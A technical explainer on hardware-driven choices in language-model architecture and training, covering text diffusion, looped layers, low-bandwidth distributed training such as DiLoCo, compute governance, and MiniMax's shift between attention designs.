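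For a single user, DiffusionGemma's fivefold speed advantage shrinks to a little over twofold when quality is roughly equal. When Gemma 4 answers without reasoning first, it matches or beats DiffusionGemma with reasoning on six of the seven tests Google used to measure speed. Gemma 4's answers in that mode average 1,816 tokens and take about 6 seconds at 303 tokens per second, while DiffusionGemma's average 4,001 tokens and take about 2.7 seconds.

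Google's team gives several reasons for the gap. They converted an existing model instead of training one for diffusion from the start, kept the retraining short, and aimed its last stage at speed. That stage also taught the model to write shorter answers, so it loses some of the benefit of long reasoning. Mercury 2's scores suggest that diffusion models can do better in maths and coding, but Inception Labs has not published the model's size, so outsiders can't compare it with an ordinary model of the same size.

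Whether diffusion is worthwhile depends largely on the number of passes. *UNIFUSION* (2026) timed versions of the small GPT-2 model converted to diffusion as they generated 512 tokens on an H100. The diffusion version was 17 times as fast as the original with 16 passes, 4 times as fast with 64, and about equally fast with 256. Using fewer passes tends to reduce quality. Before the last stage of its training, DiffusionGemma produced only about 5 tokens per pass, and when Google limited it to 48 passes per block, it often fell into repetitive loops.

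Diffusion can also revise an early token in light of a later one. Google asked Gemma 4 and DiffusionGemma, without prior reasoning, to give the value of 7 × (√(111 + 10) − 3) − 9² before showing the working. Both began with −1. Gemma 4 then worked through the sum and had to correct itself to −25, while DiffusionGemma changed its answer to −15 and then −25 as it developed the working in the same block. Predictable text, such as a data file in a fixed format, can be finished in two or three passes.

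Heavy traffic hurts diffusion for the same reason it hurts long drafts. With about 32 or more simultaneous users, Gemma 4 with speculative decoding produced more total text than DiffusionGemma. Google had not tuned its software for large batches, so that threshold may change. Diffusion reads the KV cache once per pass, or about a twentieth as often per token, which should help with agents' long inputs. The *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* leaves testing this to future work.

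Nvidia's *Nemotron-Labs-Diffusion* (2026) uses one set of weights to generate text one token at a time, by diffusion, or by drafting and checking its own text. The 8-billion-weight version produces 6 times as many tokens per pass as Qwen3-8B at comparable accuracy, and 4 times the throughput on a Blackwell GPU. Google's team measured only 1.8 tokens per pass for the 14-billion-weight version in pure diffusion mode, which suggests that Nvidia's gains depend heavily on the mode and the test.

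Diffusion models have therefore reached the market without displacing ordinary decoding. Google calls DiffusionGemma experimental, and the largest open-weight models, such as Kimi K3 and DeepSeek's, write token by token. *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model* (2026) predicts that diffusion will suit inference hardware as well as the transformer suited training, but leaves open whether diffusion can make models more capable or only faster. Diffusion is also used in speculative decoding. DFlash, the parallel drafter that DSpark builds on, is a small block-diffusion model. Its mistakes only waste time, since the main model checks every token.

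### Running the same layers again

A looped model runs each token through the same block of layers several times before picking the next token. Running an eight-layer block four times takes as much arithmetic as 32 separate layers but needs a quarter of the weights. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) treats these repeated runs as reasoning in the model's vectors instead of in text. Its two Ouro models, trained on up to 7.7 trillion tokens with four loops, have 1.4 and 2.6 billion weights and matched ordinary models with 4 and 8 billion on most tests. Looping made the models better at combining facts but did not let them store more, since looped and ordinary models both held about 2 bits per weight.

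The larger Ouro model uses each of its 2.6 billion weights four times per token. That is 10.4 billion uses, compared with 8 billion for the model it matches, so looping saved storage but not arithmetic. The models it was compared with came from other developers and had different training data.

Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, ran a more controlled test. They trained 116 small models, all of which ran each token through 20 layers. Some had 20 different layers, while others looped a shorter block two, four or eight times. The arithmetic per token stayed almost the same, while the number of weights fell to as little as 31%. They then fitted this formula:

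loss = E + A · (N₁ + r^φ · N₂)^−α + B · D^−β

N₁ is the number of weights that the model uses once per token, N₂ the number in the looped block, r the number of loops and D the number of training tokens. Another loop would help as much as another block of new layers if φ were 1, and would add nothing if φ were 0. The fitted value was 0.46, so a block that runs four times counts as about 1.9 blocks (4^0.46). A looped model with 410 million weights performed like an ordinary one with 580 million but took as much computation to train as one with a billion.

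Better designs can raise the value of a loop. Schwethelm and colleagues raised φ to 0.65 by giving the looped block two parallel residual streams. Sending the training signal back through only the last few loops, a common shortcut, lowered φ to 0.38. They found no consistent difference between looped and ordinary models on maths problems, so their results don't show whether looping helps reasoning in particular.

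Whether looping also saves bandwidth depends on where the weights are stored. At one byte per weight, the larger Ouro model takes up 2.6 GB, far more than a GPU's on-chip memory, so the GPU must read the block from HBM again for every loop. Looping therefore saves memory capacity but increases traffic to 10.4 GB per token for a single user, compared with 8 GB for the ordinary model.

A smaller looped block could stay on the chip between loops. In the largest eight-loop model that Schwethelm and colleagues consider, the block has about 123 million weights, or 123 MB at one byte each. A chip with that much free on-chip memory could load the block once and run it eight times, which raises the work from 2 operations per byte loaded to 16. But the whole model has only about 350 million weights, and a single layer of a large commercial model has many times more.

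Large batches spread the repeated weight reads over more tokens, but they also use up the idle arithmetic capacity, so each loop then adds its full computing time. Looping also doesn't shrink the KV cache, because each pass through the block creates its own keys and values. Schwethelm and colleagues calculate that an eight-loop model with as many weights as an ordinary 20-layer one needs 6.6 times the cache and 6.4 times the arithmetic per token.

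A looped model can do less arithmetic by stopping early on easy tokens. After each loop, a small gate in Ouro estimates the probability of stopping, and the model stops once the accumulated probability passes a threshold. But tokens in the same batch then finish at different times, so the serving software needs special scheduling to refill the empty places. Adding loops for hard tokens works less well. In *Parcae*'s experiments (2026), quality levelled off at about the average number of loops used in training, and Ouro also showed no gains beyond its trained depth. *Parcae* also reports that models trained with more loops need more of them at run time to reach the same quality, though its evidence comes only from small models.

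Huginn and Ouro, the large looped models that Schwethelm and colleagues cite, have only about 3 billion weights each. Looping on a GPU saves memory capacity, the cheapest of the main resources, but uses more arithmetic and sometimes more bandwidth. Mixture of experts makes the opposite trade. Looping makes more sense on phones, which have little memory, or on chips such as Groq's and Cerebras's, where capacity is scarcer than bandwidth.

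## Can one model be trained over slow links?

The designs described so far mostly save traffic between a chip and its memory, or between chips in the same data centre, but training can also run short of bandwidth between buildings. A company may want to spread one run over several sites because no single site can supply enough electricity, and small groups may want to pool machines connected only by the internet. Ordinary training does not work over such slow links, because at every step it exchanges as many numbers as the model has weights. Newer methods exchange updates only once every few dozen or few hundred steps, and one group used such a method to train a model with 72 billion weights over the internet. These methods reduce the model's quality somewhat, and the loss grows with the number of sites.

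### Why every step sends the whole model

Large training runs usually use data parallelism, in which several groups of chips, called workers, each hold a copy of the model and process different text. Each worker computes a gradient, which specifies how each weight should change. The workers average their gradients and all apply the same update, so their copies stay identical. A gradient has one number per weight, so it is as large as the model.

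Suppose two sites train a model with 100 billion weights, send each number in 2 bytes, and share a link of 100 gigabits per second (Gbps), which is 12.5 GB per second:

100 billion × 2 bytes ÷ 12.5 GB/s = 16 seconds per step

If the arithmetic takes 5 seconds, the chips sit idle for about three quarters of the time. Adding sites increases the idle time. The usual method passes partial sums around a ring, and each of D sites sends 2(D − 1)/D times the size of the gradient, so eight sites would need 28 seconds to exchange gradients. Home connections are far too slow. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that at 60 megabits per second (Mbps), one step of DeepSeek-V3's training would take about 8 days and the whole run 5,000 years.

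Most of this traffic is avoidable. If the two sites train separately for 500 steps and then exchange their accumulated changes at 4 bits per weight, each exchange moves 50 GB and takes 4 seconds. That averages 8 milliseconds per step, 2,000 times less than before.

### Training apart, then merging

DiLoCo, short for distributed low-communication training, is the best-known method of this kind. Arthur Douillard and colleagues introduced it in 2023. It repeats five steps:

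1. Every worker starts from the same shared weights θ.
2. Each worker m trains on its own text for H steps with an ordinary optimizer, usually AdamW, and arrives at its own weights θₘ.
3. Each worker computes its difference from the shared copy, Δₘ = θ − θₘ.
4. The M workers average their differences.
5. An outer optimizer treats the average as a gradient and updates the shared weights.

In symbols, with η as the outer step size and μ as the momentum, a number between 0 and 1:

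Δ = (1/M) · Σ Δₘ

v ← μ · v + Δ

θ ← θ − η · (Δ + μ · v)

The vector v sums the changes from past merges, with older changes counting less. Changes that recur build up in v, while those in random directions tend to cancel. Without momentum and with η set to 1, the update would replace θ with the average of the workers' weights, which gives much worse models.

*Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) traces the idea to federated learning, in which phones or other devices train on private data and send back only their changes to the model. If the workers take a plain average after every step, the scheme is the same as ordinary data-parallel training with a simple optimizer.

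DiLoCo cuts total traffic by a factor of H, but the link sits idle for most of each round and then has to carry the whole model at once. Streaming DiLoCo (2025) divides the weights into fragments and merges each one at a different step. Workers keep training while a fragment is in transit and apply the merged version a few steps later. This spreads out the traffic and keeps workers from waiting on the link, as long as the merged fragment does not arrive too late.

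### Workers that do not wait for each other

Both versions still keep the workers in step, so one broken chip can hold up all of them. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) lets each worker run at its own pace. A separate program called the synchronizer keeps the shared weights on ordinary processors. In the paper's setup, the model is split into 24 fragments, and at each step the synchronizer collects one fragment from whichever workers are available. It waits briefly for slower workers, merges what it has, and sends the result back. Workers that have processed more text since the last merge count for more in the next one. A worker that has been disconnected for a long time copies the current state from a healthy one and rejoins.

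In a test with eight workers on two generations of Google's TPUs, waiting briefly for other workers before each merge kept the chips fully busy, and the model averaged 37.0 on image tasks. Waiting for all eight raised the score slightly, to 37.6, but kept the chips usefully busy only 84% of the time. Merging as soon as any one worker was ready also kept the chips fully busy, but the score fell to 25.7.

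Decoupled DiLoCo needs far less bandwidth than data-parallel training. Douillard, Rush and colleagues simulated a model with 5 billion weights, eight data centres and steps of one second. To keep the chips calculating 95% of the time, data-parallel training needs 198 Gbps, while Decoupled DiLoCo needs 3.3 Gbps with 16-bit numbers and 0.84 Gbps with 4-bit ones. With five-second steps, data-parallel training needs 40 Gbps and the 4-bit version of Decoupled DiLoCo needs 0.17 Gbps. Traffic grows in proportion to the weights, so the 4-bit version would need about 3.4 Gbps for a model with 100 billion weights and the same step length.

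They also simulated hardware failures, assuming that each chip fails once a year on average. With 1.2 million chips, one would fail about every 26 seconds. The table gives the share of chip time that goes into useful training.

| Simulated chips | Data-parallel, stops at each failure | Data-parallel, continues with fewer chips | Decoupled DiLoCo, 8 workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150,000 | 72% | 88% | 98% |
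| 300,000 | 57% | 80% | 96% |
| 600,000 | 38% | 69% | 94% |
| 1.2 million | 27% | 58% | 88% |
| 2.4 million | 18% | 40% | 80% |

The announcement of *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) compares 88% with 27%, but the fairer comparison is with the 58% that data-parallel training reaches when it can continue with fewer chips. The simulation also assumes a high failure rate. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) cites Meta's count of 419 hardware failures in 54 days on 16,384 GPUs, or one failure per chip in almost six years. At that rate, 1.2 million chips would fail about as often as 200,000 chips in the simulation. The comparison would then be about 97% with 85%, which is still a large gain on a cluster of that size.

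The most realistic test trained a model with 12 billion weights on eight workers in four regions of the United States, over links of 2 to 5 Gbps. Sending a full 16-bit gradient over one of these links takes 38 to 96 seconds, while sending a twenty-fourth of it takes 1.6 to 4 seconds. The run was about as fast as one with all the workers in one data centre. The announcement also reports that it was more than 20 times faster than conventional methods, but the technical paper calls that comparison "somewhat contrived", because a company planning a data-parallel run across regions would first reserve far more bandwidth.

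Other groups want to remove the single merge. Hewa Koneputugodage, Ajanthan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* that one failed link can abort a ring exchange and force every worker to retry. Their workers average the previous round's weights in the background and, if necessary, also exchange their newest changes in random pairs. A missed exchange leaves the workers' copies of the model slightly further apart but doesn't stop training. In *SPICE*, by Cagnasso, Kopyshevskiy and colleagues (2026), each worker sends a few peers only the weights that have changed most, and chooses new peers every round. With 16 workers, each worker sends 1.875 numbers per weight in a ring exchange and 0.125 in SPICE. In quality tests on a model with only 134 million weights, SPICE beat the other peer-to-peer methods they tried.

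### What rare merging costs in quality

When workers train separately, their models diverge, and the average of several good models is not necessarily good. *AutoLoCo* (2026) compares three methods in one small setup. Data-parallel training reached a loss of 2.723 on held-out text. DiLoCo reached 2.802 with 100 merges, and a variant that adapts the time between merges reached 2.784 with 73. DiLoCo's perplexity was about 8% higher than that of data-parallel training.

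The gap seems to shrink as training gets longer. Douillard, Rush and colleagues trained a model with 2 billion weights on three amounts of text, with eight workers in the decoupled version:

| Training tokens | Text tasks, data-parallel | Text tasks, decoupled | Image tasks, data-parallel | Image tasks, decoupled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 billion | 55.1 | 54.4 | 38.2 | 37.6 |
| 260 billion | 61.8 | 62.1 | 47.8 | 47.4 |
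| 1.3 trillion | 64.5 | 64.9 | 50.6 | 52.1 |

The paper describes the two methods as equal in quality, which is true for text. On image tasks, the decoupled versions of larger models scored lower, by 2.1 points at 5 billion weights and 0.9 points at 9 billion. No published comparison of this kind uses a model close to frontier size.

Adding workers can reduce a model's quality. Going from 8 to 16 workers left the 2-billion-weight model's text score unchanged but lowered its image score from 37.6 to 33.6. Epoch AI interprets earlier experiments as showing that training with eight workers wastes about a third of the computation. It extrapolates that 10,000 workers would need six times as much computation as a single cluster to get the same result.

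Part of the loss occurs because different workers' changes are nearly perpendicular to each other. The average of 16 perpendicular vectors of equal length is only a quarter as long as each one, so the merged model moves too little. Douillard, Rush and colleagues therefore average the lengths and directions separately, which restores the length. With 16 workers, this raised the image score from 28.2 to the 33.6 reported above.

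*MuLoCo* instead changes the optimizer inside each worker from AdamW to the newer Muon. AdamW adjusts the step for each weight separately, while Muon reshapes the update of a whole weight matrix so that a few directions don't dominate it. The workers' updates are then more consistent and merge better. MuLoCo beat DiLoCo at every model size tested, degraded less with many workers, and remained competitive with data-parallel training at 15 billion weights.

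Longer gaps between merges also hurt. The original DiLoCo experiments went up to 500 steps between merges with little degradation, but recent large runs merge more often and compress more. Compression also has a limit. In Decoupled DiLoCo, using 4-bit instead of 16-bit numbers raised the loss by only 0.09%, but using 2-bit numbers raised it by 32%.

### Splitting the model itself

In DiLoCo every site holds the whole model, so the model must fit on the site with the least memory. This is especially wasteful for a mixture-of-experts model, because each token uses only a few of the experts that every site must store and merge. *FoMoE* (Sani, Cao and colleagues, 2026) gives each site only some of the experts, along with a full copy of everything else. If the router picks an expert that the site does not hold, the site skips it. The assignment can stay fixed, so that experts specialise, or change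 at random every few rounds, so that each expert trains on more varied data.

If eight sites train a model with 60% of its weights in experts, and each expert is stored at two sites, then each site holds a quarter of the experts plus all the other weights. That is 55% of the model, and the site sends only that much at each merge. In their trained models, Sani and colleagues cut traffic by up to 1.42 times compared with other methods that merge rarely, and by up to 45 times compared with data-parallel training, without a loss in perplexity. Most of the saving therefore comes from merging rarely. The share of weights in experts rises from about 20% in a model with 150 million weights to more than 60% at 26 billion, so splitting the experts should save more in larger models. The figures for models around 100 billion weights are calculated, not measured in training.

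Small participants can also share one copy of the model, each holding a few layers. At every step, they must pass the tokens' activation vectors from one to the next and the gradients back. This traffic grows with the width of the model, while the arithmetic grows with the square of the width, so larger models suffer less from a slow link. Even so, the vectors need heavy compression. In *Heterogeneous Low-Bandwidth Pre-Training of LLMs*, Obeidi, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) shortened them to an eighth of their length in a model with 512 million weights, and perplexity rose from 15.4 to 17.1. When only half of the copies used compression, it was 16.9. For a model with 70 billion weights split into four parts, they calculate that such compression would keep the chips busy more than 97% of the time on links of 100 Mbps to 1 Gbps.

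### Training over the public internet

Covenant-72B, from March 2026, was at that time the largest model trained by separate participants over the internet. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi et al., 2026) describes a run open to anyone with at least eight of Nvidia's B200 GPUs. At least 70 participants took part in total, and about 17 contributed to each merge on average. Since strangers might send useless or harmful updates, a validator checked whether the updates lowered the loss on small samples of text, and scaled them so that no participant could dominate.

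The participants trained for 30 steps, about 20 minutes, and then merged their weight changes. Each participant sent only the 64 largest of every 4,096 changes, using 2 bits for each value and 12 for its position. This compressed the data 146 times, from 131,072 bits to 896. Each participant kept the unsent changes and added them to the next round, which probably explains why 2-bit values worked here and failed for Decoupled DiLoCo. A merge took 70 seconds on average, so the chips trained for 94.5% of the time. The figure was 82% for INTELLECT-1, a 2024 run with a seventh as many weights.

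Lidin and colleagues give the connection limits as 500 Mbps down and 110 Mbps up. But with their settings, each participant had to fetch about 2 GB from each of up to 19 others, which would take up to about ten minutes in total at 500 Mbps. The real connections were probably several times faster, or the limits applied to each GPU separately. Either way, the participants were more like small data centres than home users.

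The table compares the model with others trained over the internet and with two trained on ordinary clusters. K2 Diamond comes from the LLM360 project and is unrelated to Moonshot's Kimi K2.

| | INTELLECT-1 | Consilience | Covenant-72B | K2 Diamond | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 10B | 40B | 72B | 65B | 70B |
| Training tokens | 1T | 1.2T | 1.1T | 1.4T | 2T |
| Trained over | internet | internet | internet | one cluster | one cluster |
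| MMLU (exam questions) | 32.7 | 24.2 | 67.1 | 65.5 | 65.6 |
| HellaSwag (everyday reasoning) | 70.3 | 63.7 | 80.6 | 82.9 | 84.3 |

Covenant-72B matched the 2023 model Llama 2 after training on about half as much text, though their training data and methods also differed. *ImportAI 449*, an issue of an AI research newsletter, judged that Covenant-72B would have pleased users in 2023 or 2024 but was a bit old-fashioned for 2026. Training it took about 5 × 10²³ operations, a sixth as many as Kimi K2. Epoch AI estimated that the largest training runs over the internet in 2025 used about a thousandth of the compute of the largest runs anywhere.

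That gap could narrow. Epoch AI found that the computation used in such runs had grown about 20-fold per year since 2020, against 5-fold for frontier models. If both trends continued, the gap would close in about five and a half years. Epoch AI considers the bandwidth problem solvable and the supply of chips the harder limit. For comparison, it looks at two other networks of independent machines. At its peak, Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, could have performed about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days, enough to train a model of GPT-4's generation. A network of AI chips that cost as much as Bitcoin's machines, around $30 billion, could train a model with about 3 × 10²⁷ operations, enough for a frontier model at the end of 2025. Epoch AI concludes that internet training could grow 30- to 3,000-fold but will probably not catch up with frontier training this decade.

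### Why reinforcement learning tolerates slow links

After pretraining on existing text, developers improve a model with reinforcement learning. The model writes many attempts at a task, a program scores them, and an update makes the better attempts more likely. Writing the attempts takes more chip time than learning from them, because memory bandwidth limits decode.

In reinforcement learning, the work of writing attempts is easy to divide among machines. Each machine needs a copy of the model and a task, and it sends back text, which takes up only tens of kilobytes for an attempt of 10,000 tokens. The new weights are much larger, but they travel only one way, and the machine can keep writing with the old version while they arrive. For a model with 32 billion weights at 2 bytes each, a 1 Gbps connection delivers them in under nine minutes. Epoch AI reports that developers commonly let these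 machines run two to five updates behind. In pretraining, by contrast, every worker produces an update as large as the model.

In 2025, the startup Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-2, a model with 32 billion weights, on attempts collected from more than 800 machines. The software discarded groups of attempts that were all equally good or bad, because they don't show what to change. The scattered machines did four times as much computation as those that updated the weights. The updates still benefit from fast links, and the trainer must run the current model over old attempts again before learning from them. Reinforcement learning also starts from a pretrained model. Prime Intellect trained the successor, INTELLECT-3, in a single cluster.

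### Finding out where a model is trained

Many proposals for regulating AI depend on outsiders being able to see large training runs. Some laws, including the EU's AI Act, place extra duties on models trained with more than a set number of operations. Governments can check compliance most easily if such runs need huge data centres, because their buildings and power use are hard to hide. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that large runs could become harder to see within a decade if distributed training keeps improving. It also argues that limits on networking equipment would probably not help much, since large runs can now work with a hundredth of the usual bandwidth. Rahman, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, estimates that training spread over many small sites could exceed the thresholds in existing and proposed rules, though at higher cost and with much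 lower efficiency.

The estimate goes far beyond the evidence. Rahman's simulator takes its main efficiency figures from experiments with at most 16 billion weights and 16 copies of the model, and extrapolates them by up to 300 times in model size and 250 times in the number of copies. Rahman expects the basic finding to hold but calls the exact values substantially uncertain at the largest scales. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* also leaves open whether such training can keep up with the frontier. Companies that can afford to train a frontier model can also afford a proper data centre, which needs fewer chips for the same training.

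A run spread over many places is also less efficient. It needs more chips in total, more purchases and more staff, which makes registers of chip ownership, financial audits and rewards for whistleblowers more useful to regulators. Rahman recommends combining these with short-notice inspections, and proposes requiring registration for groups of chips above a certain amount of memory, not only those above a certain speed.

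A more immediate difficulty is measuring training runs that large companies split between their own data centres. Sani and colleagues cite Google's Gemini 2.5 as a model trained across connected data centres, and Decoupled DiLoCo makes such runs practical without special links. Outsiders can still detect each site by its size and power use, but they can infer little from this about whether two sites are training one model or two. To count the operations that went into a model, they would need the company's records from every site.

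## Do hardware limits decide which design wins?

Hardware limits narrow the choice of architectures, but the evidence doesn't show that they decide which one prevails. They make some designs too expensive to run at scale and give companies a steady reason to adopt designs that save memory traffic. Most of the designs described so far do this, and most successful large models use at least one of them. Several affordable designs usually remain, though, and companies seem to choose among them mainly by output quality and the state of the software. MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, switched from a hybrid design to full attention and then to sparse attention in about a year, although its chips had the same weakness throughout.

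### Two accounts of why ideas win

The AI researcher Sara Hooker (2020) introduced the term "hardware lottery" for cases in which an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better than its rivals. Hooker's main example is neural networks. Researchers invented backpropagation, the standard way of training them, in 1963 and had applied it to deep image-recognition networks by 1989, but the field did not widely accept the approach until the 2010s. General-purpose processors quickly ran out of memory bandwidth on the large matrix products that neural networks require. GPUs, originally built for video games, were better suited to this work. In 2012 a Google project needed 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognised cats, and a year later another team did the same task with two processor cores and four GPUs.

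Software can have the same effect. Until the mid-1990s most AI researchers worked in LISP and Prolog, languages that suited logical rules and made neural networks awkward to write. Hooker worries that today's chips, built around matrix multiplication, make it more expensive to try anything else. Capsule networks, an unusual image-recognition design, run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on GPUs and TPUs. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) suggests that chips optimised for transformers could likewise lead language-model researchers to neglect text diffusion.

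Beren Millidge argued in August 2026 that the purpose of architecture research is to remove whatever currently stops models from improving as they grow. Attention removed two such bottlenecks, the fixed-size memory of recurrent networks and the fading of the training signal over long texts. Faster chips would not have fixed the fading. Another bottleneck is that attention scores can become so large in bigger models that training turns unstable. Rescaling the queries and keys prevents this and hardly affects small models. Hardware limits therefore explain only some of the bottlenecks Millidge lists, mainly those that come from reading the KV cache, doing attention's quadratic arithmetic and using every weight for every token.

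Hooker and Millidge agree that an idea cannot succeed until machines can run it at scale, but they disagree about whether the winning idea is also the better one. Hooker treats success and merit as separate questions, and thinks GPUs became the standard through an accident of the games market. Millidge thinks accident played a much smaller part, because the advantage of storing more and reading less comes from physics as well as from Nvidia's current products.

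Much of the disagreement is about what to hold fixed when comparing designs. A design that wastes bandwidth is worse on a fixed budget with today's chips. It might be better given a fixed amount of training on an ideal machine, but nobody can run that comparison at scale. Hooker concedes that there are too few data points to say how a failed idea would have done on different hardware. Millidge's account is weak in explaining successes, because almost any successful component can be described afterwards as removing a bottleneck.

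Text diffusion fits poorly with the simplest version of either view. It uses spare arithmetic to save bandwidth, which Millidge considers worthwhile on current GPUs, so it should have a hardware advantage. Yet ordinary decoding still dominates, and the diffusion models that have been measured mostly score lower. A better test would be a case where the bottleneck stayed the same while the design changed, or where the hardware changed and the designers explained their response.

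### MiniMax changes its mind twice

*MiniMax-M1* (2025) describes a reasoning model that mixes full attention with Lightning Attention, MiniMax's form of linear attention. The model follows the pattern of the earlier MiniMax-Text-01, which used linear attention in seven of every eight layers. M2, released in October 2025, went back to full attention in all 62 layers. Because so many people asked why, Haohai Sun, the head of pretraining for M2, published an explanation titled *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?*

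Sun's main reason was that MiniMax could not reliably measure how much quality it lost by using more efficient attention. During the development of Text-01, the hybrid looked as good as full attention on the tests then in use, which covered general knowledge, reasoning, maths and long documents. At a larger scale, it was clearly worse at multi-hop reasoning (combining facts from several places). MiniMax then built substitute tests for this weakness and improved the hybrid until it seemed to match full attention. Sun could not say whether those tests would still predict real performance in a bigger model, or whether the hybrid had other weaknesses. Harder tasks also need far more computation to separate a real difference from noise, and new training data can reverse an earlier result.

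Text-01 scored 94.7 on the RULER retrieval test with inputs of 128,000 tokens, the highest RULER score in the comparison in Chen and colleagues' survey and above several models with full attention. This supports the complaint about tests, because a model can evidently do very well on a standard long-input test and still have the weakness that Sun describes.

The other reason was immature software. Many linear-attention designs are limited by memory speed even during training. Linear attention is also more sensitive to rounding, and M1 ran into serious precision problems during reinforcement learning. Serving software lacked good ways to reuse stored conversations or to combine linear attention with speculative decoding. In theory, linear attention needs less computation than full attention once the input reaches a few thousand tokens, but these problems kept MiniMax from benefiting. Sun thought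 they were all solvable. Raschka, in *MiniMax M2 Technical Report Notes*, likewise treats them as constraints of particular implementations rather than inherent limits.

*The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) reports numbers for full attention and for a hybrid in which some of the attention covers only a sliding window of recent tokens. This hybrid is a different design from M1's. The last three rows of the table are for fine-tuned models.

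| Test | Full attention | Sliding-window hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 85.5 | 85.6 |
| Finding the commonest words in 32,000 tokens | 99 | 99 |
| Finding the commonest words in 128,000 tokens | 90 | 72 |
| Translating a rare language from a reference book | 60.0 | 45.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 54.7 | 50.2 |
| τ²-Bench telecom (customer service) | 32.5 | 21.0 |
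| τ²-Bench retail (customer service) | 62.3 | 67.5 |

The hybrid keeps up on short inputs but falls behind on long ones. Sun argues that a model learns early in pretraining which attention heads should search the whole text. MiniMax converted a model that had already learned this, and further training could hardly change which heads did so. A model trained with windowed attention from the start might do better, and Sun recommends looking at OpenAI's GPT-OSS, Meta's CWM and Google's Gemma. MiniMax gives no scores showing the multi-hop deficit for the linear attention that M2 actually abandoned, so outsiders have to trust MiniMax about its size.

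### What M3 changed

M3 followed in mid-2026 with sparse attention. Lai, Xu and colleagues (2026) explain in *MiniMax Sparse Attention* that they built it on ordinary attention to reuse existing software and hardware. For each new token, every group of heads picks 16 blocks of 128 earlier tokens each and reads their uncompressed keys and values.

Hardware shaped the details directly. When a chip reads an input, the obvious order is to take the queries one at a time and load the blocks that each one picked. In MiniMax's test model, 16 query heads share each set of keys and values, so this order yields about 16 operations per byte. MiniMax's code takes the blocks one at a time instead, and gathers all the queries that picked each block. It has to store and merge partial results, but the ratio rises to about two thirds of the block length:

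⅔ × 128 ≈ 85 operations per byte

Large blocks therefore keep the arithmetic circuits busier. They also leave fewer candidates to rank, and Lai and colleagues chose the size and number of blocks partly to suit their fast ranking code.

M3's speed figures come from two comparisons, both at a million tokens of input.

| Comparison | Reading the input | Writing the output |
|---|---|---|
| Test model with 109 billion weights, sparse against full attention, on H800s | 14.2 times as fast | 7.6 times as fast |
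| M3 against M2 | 9.7 times as fast | 15.6 times as fast |

The figures in the lower row come from VentureBeat's *MiniMax teases upcoming M3 model with new sparse attention mechanism*. In its launch announcement, MiniMax gives them as more than 9 and more than 15 times, and says M3 uses a twentieth of its predecessor's computation per token. M2 accepts only 192,000 tokens, so it could not have been used at the length in question. The upper row isolates the effect of attention better, because both versions have the same heads.

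The operation count for the test model fell further than the running time, by a factor of 28.4. With N for the input length, and index vectors of 128 numbers (the size that reproduces the published factor), the formulas in Lai and colleagues give:

full attention: 2 × 64 × 128 × N² = 16,384 N²

sparse attention: 4 × 128 × N² + 4 × 64 × 128 × 2,048 × N

At a million tokens, almost 90% of the remaining operations go into scoring earlier tokens to decide which blocks to read. This scoring still grows with the square of the input length, so the saving can never exceed a factor of 32.

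Sparse attention matched or slightly beat full attention on quality. A test model trained with it from the start on 3 trillion tokens scored 67.2 on MMLU, against 67.0 for full attention, and 77.5 against 75.0 on RULER at 32,000 tokens. Lai and colleagues also converted a model after 2.6 trillion tokens of full-attention training. After extra training on long inputs, it scored 72.1 on RULER at 128,000 tokens, against 72.0. Conversion worked here but failed with sliding windows, which fits Sun's explanation, because a head that can still reach any part of the text can keep performing the same function.

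Those tests only partly resolve Sun's doubts. They are mostly standard benchmarks, the kind that did not reveal the earlier deficit. The converted model lost a point on following chains of variables and 2.1 points on ranking retrieved passages, and Lai and colleagues list the remaining gap in long-input retrieval as future work. For agent tasks, they report how well the models predict text from the tasks but not how often the models complete them.

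The software gap closed faster. M3 keeps an ordinary cache, which makes stored conversations easier to reuse than a recurrent state would. The vLLM project says its widely used serving program supported M3 from the first day, and that its work for the release covered prefix caching and speculative decoding, two of the gaps Sun had listed.

Reading a long cache was slow relative to arithmetic for all three models. If that limit had decided the design, M2 would have kept linear attention. M2 did reduce its hardware demands in other ways. It uses 9.8 billion of its 230 billion weights per token, while M1 used about 46 billion of 456 billion, and its shorter maximum input kept the quadratic growth in computation manageable. MiniMax stayed with mixture of experts and changed only its approach to attention, where the savings put quality at risk. The cache bottleneck also became more severe as agents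 pushed inputs towards a million tokens.

The sequence fits both Hooker's point about software and Millidge's remark that bottlenecks start as small inefficiencies and grow with scale, which also explains why small tests missed the problem in Text-01. It rules out the stronger claim that matching the hardware best is enough for a design to win. However, this is one company's account of its own decisions, and by the time of M3 MiniMax could also learn from DeepSeek's published sparse attention.

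### What the export limits changed

The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. Nvidia responded with the H800, which met the rules, and then with the H20 after the government tightened them in 2023. Nvidia weakened a different part of each chip, so together they come close to a natural experiment. The figures are from Nvidia's specifications, except for the last row, which is derived from them.

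| | H100 | H800 | H20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit operations per second | 989 trillion | 989 trillion | 148 trillion |
| Memory capacity | 80 GB | 80 GB | 96 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 3.35 TB/s | 3.35 TB/s | 4.0 TB/s |
| Links within a server | 900 GB/s | 400 GB/s | 900 GB/s |
| Operations per byte needed to stay busy | 295 | 295 | 37 |

Zhao and colleagues attribute two of DeepSeek's choices for V3 to the H800's slow links. DeepSeek routed each token to at most four servers, and during training it avoided the common practice of splitting individual matrices across the chips of a server. The second choice changes only how engineers divide the work, not what the model computes.

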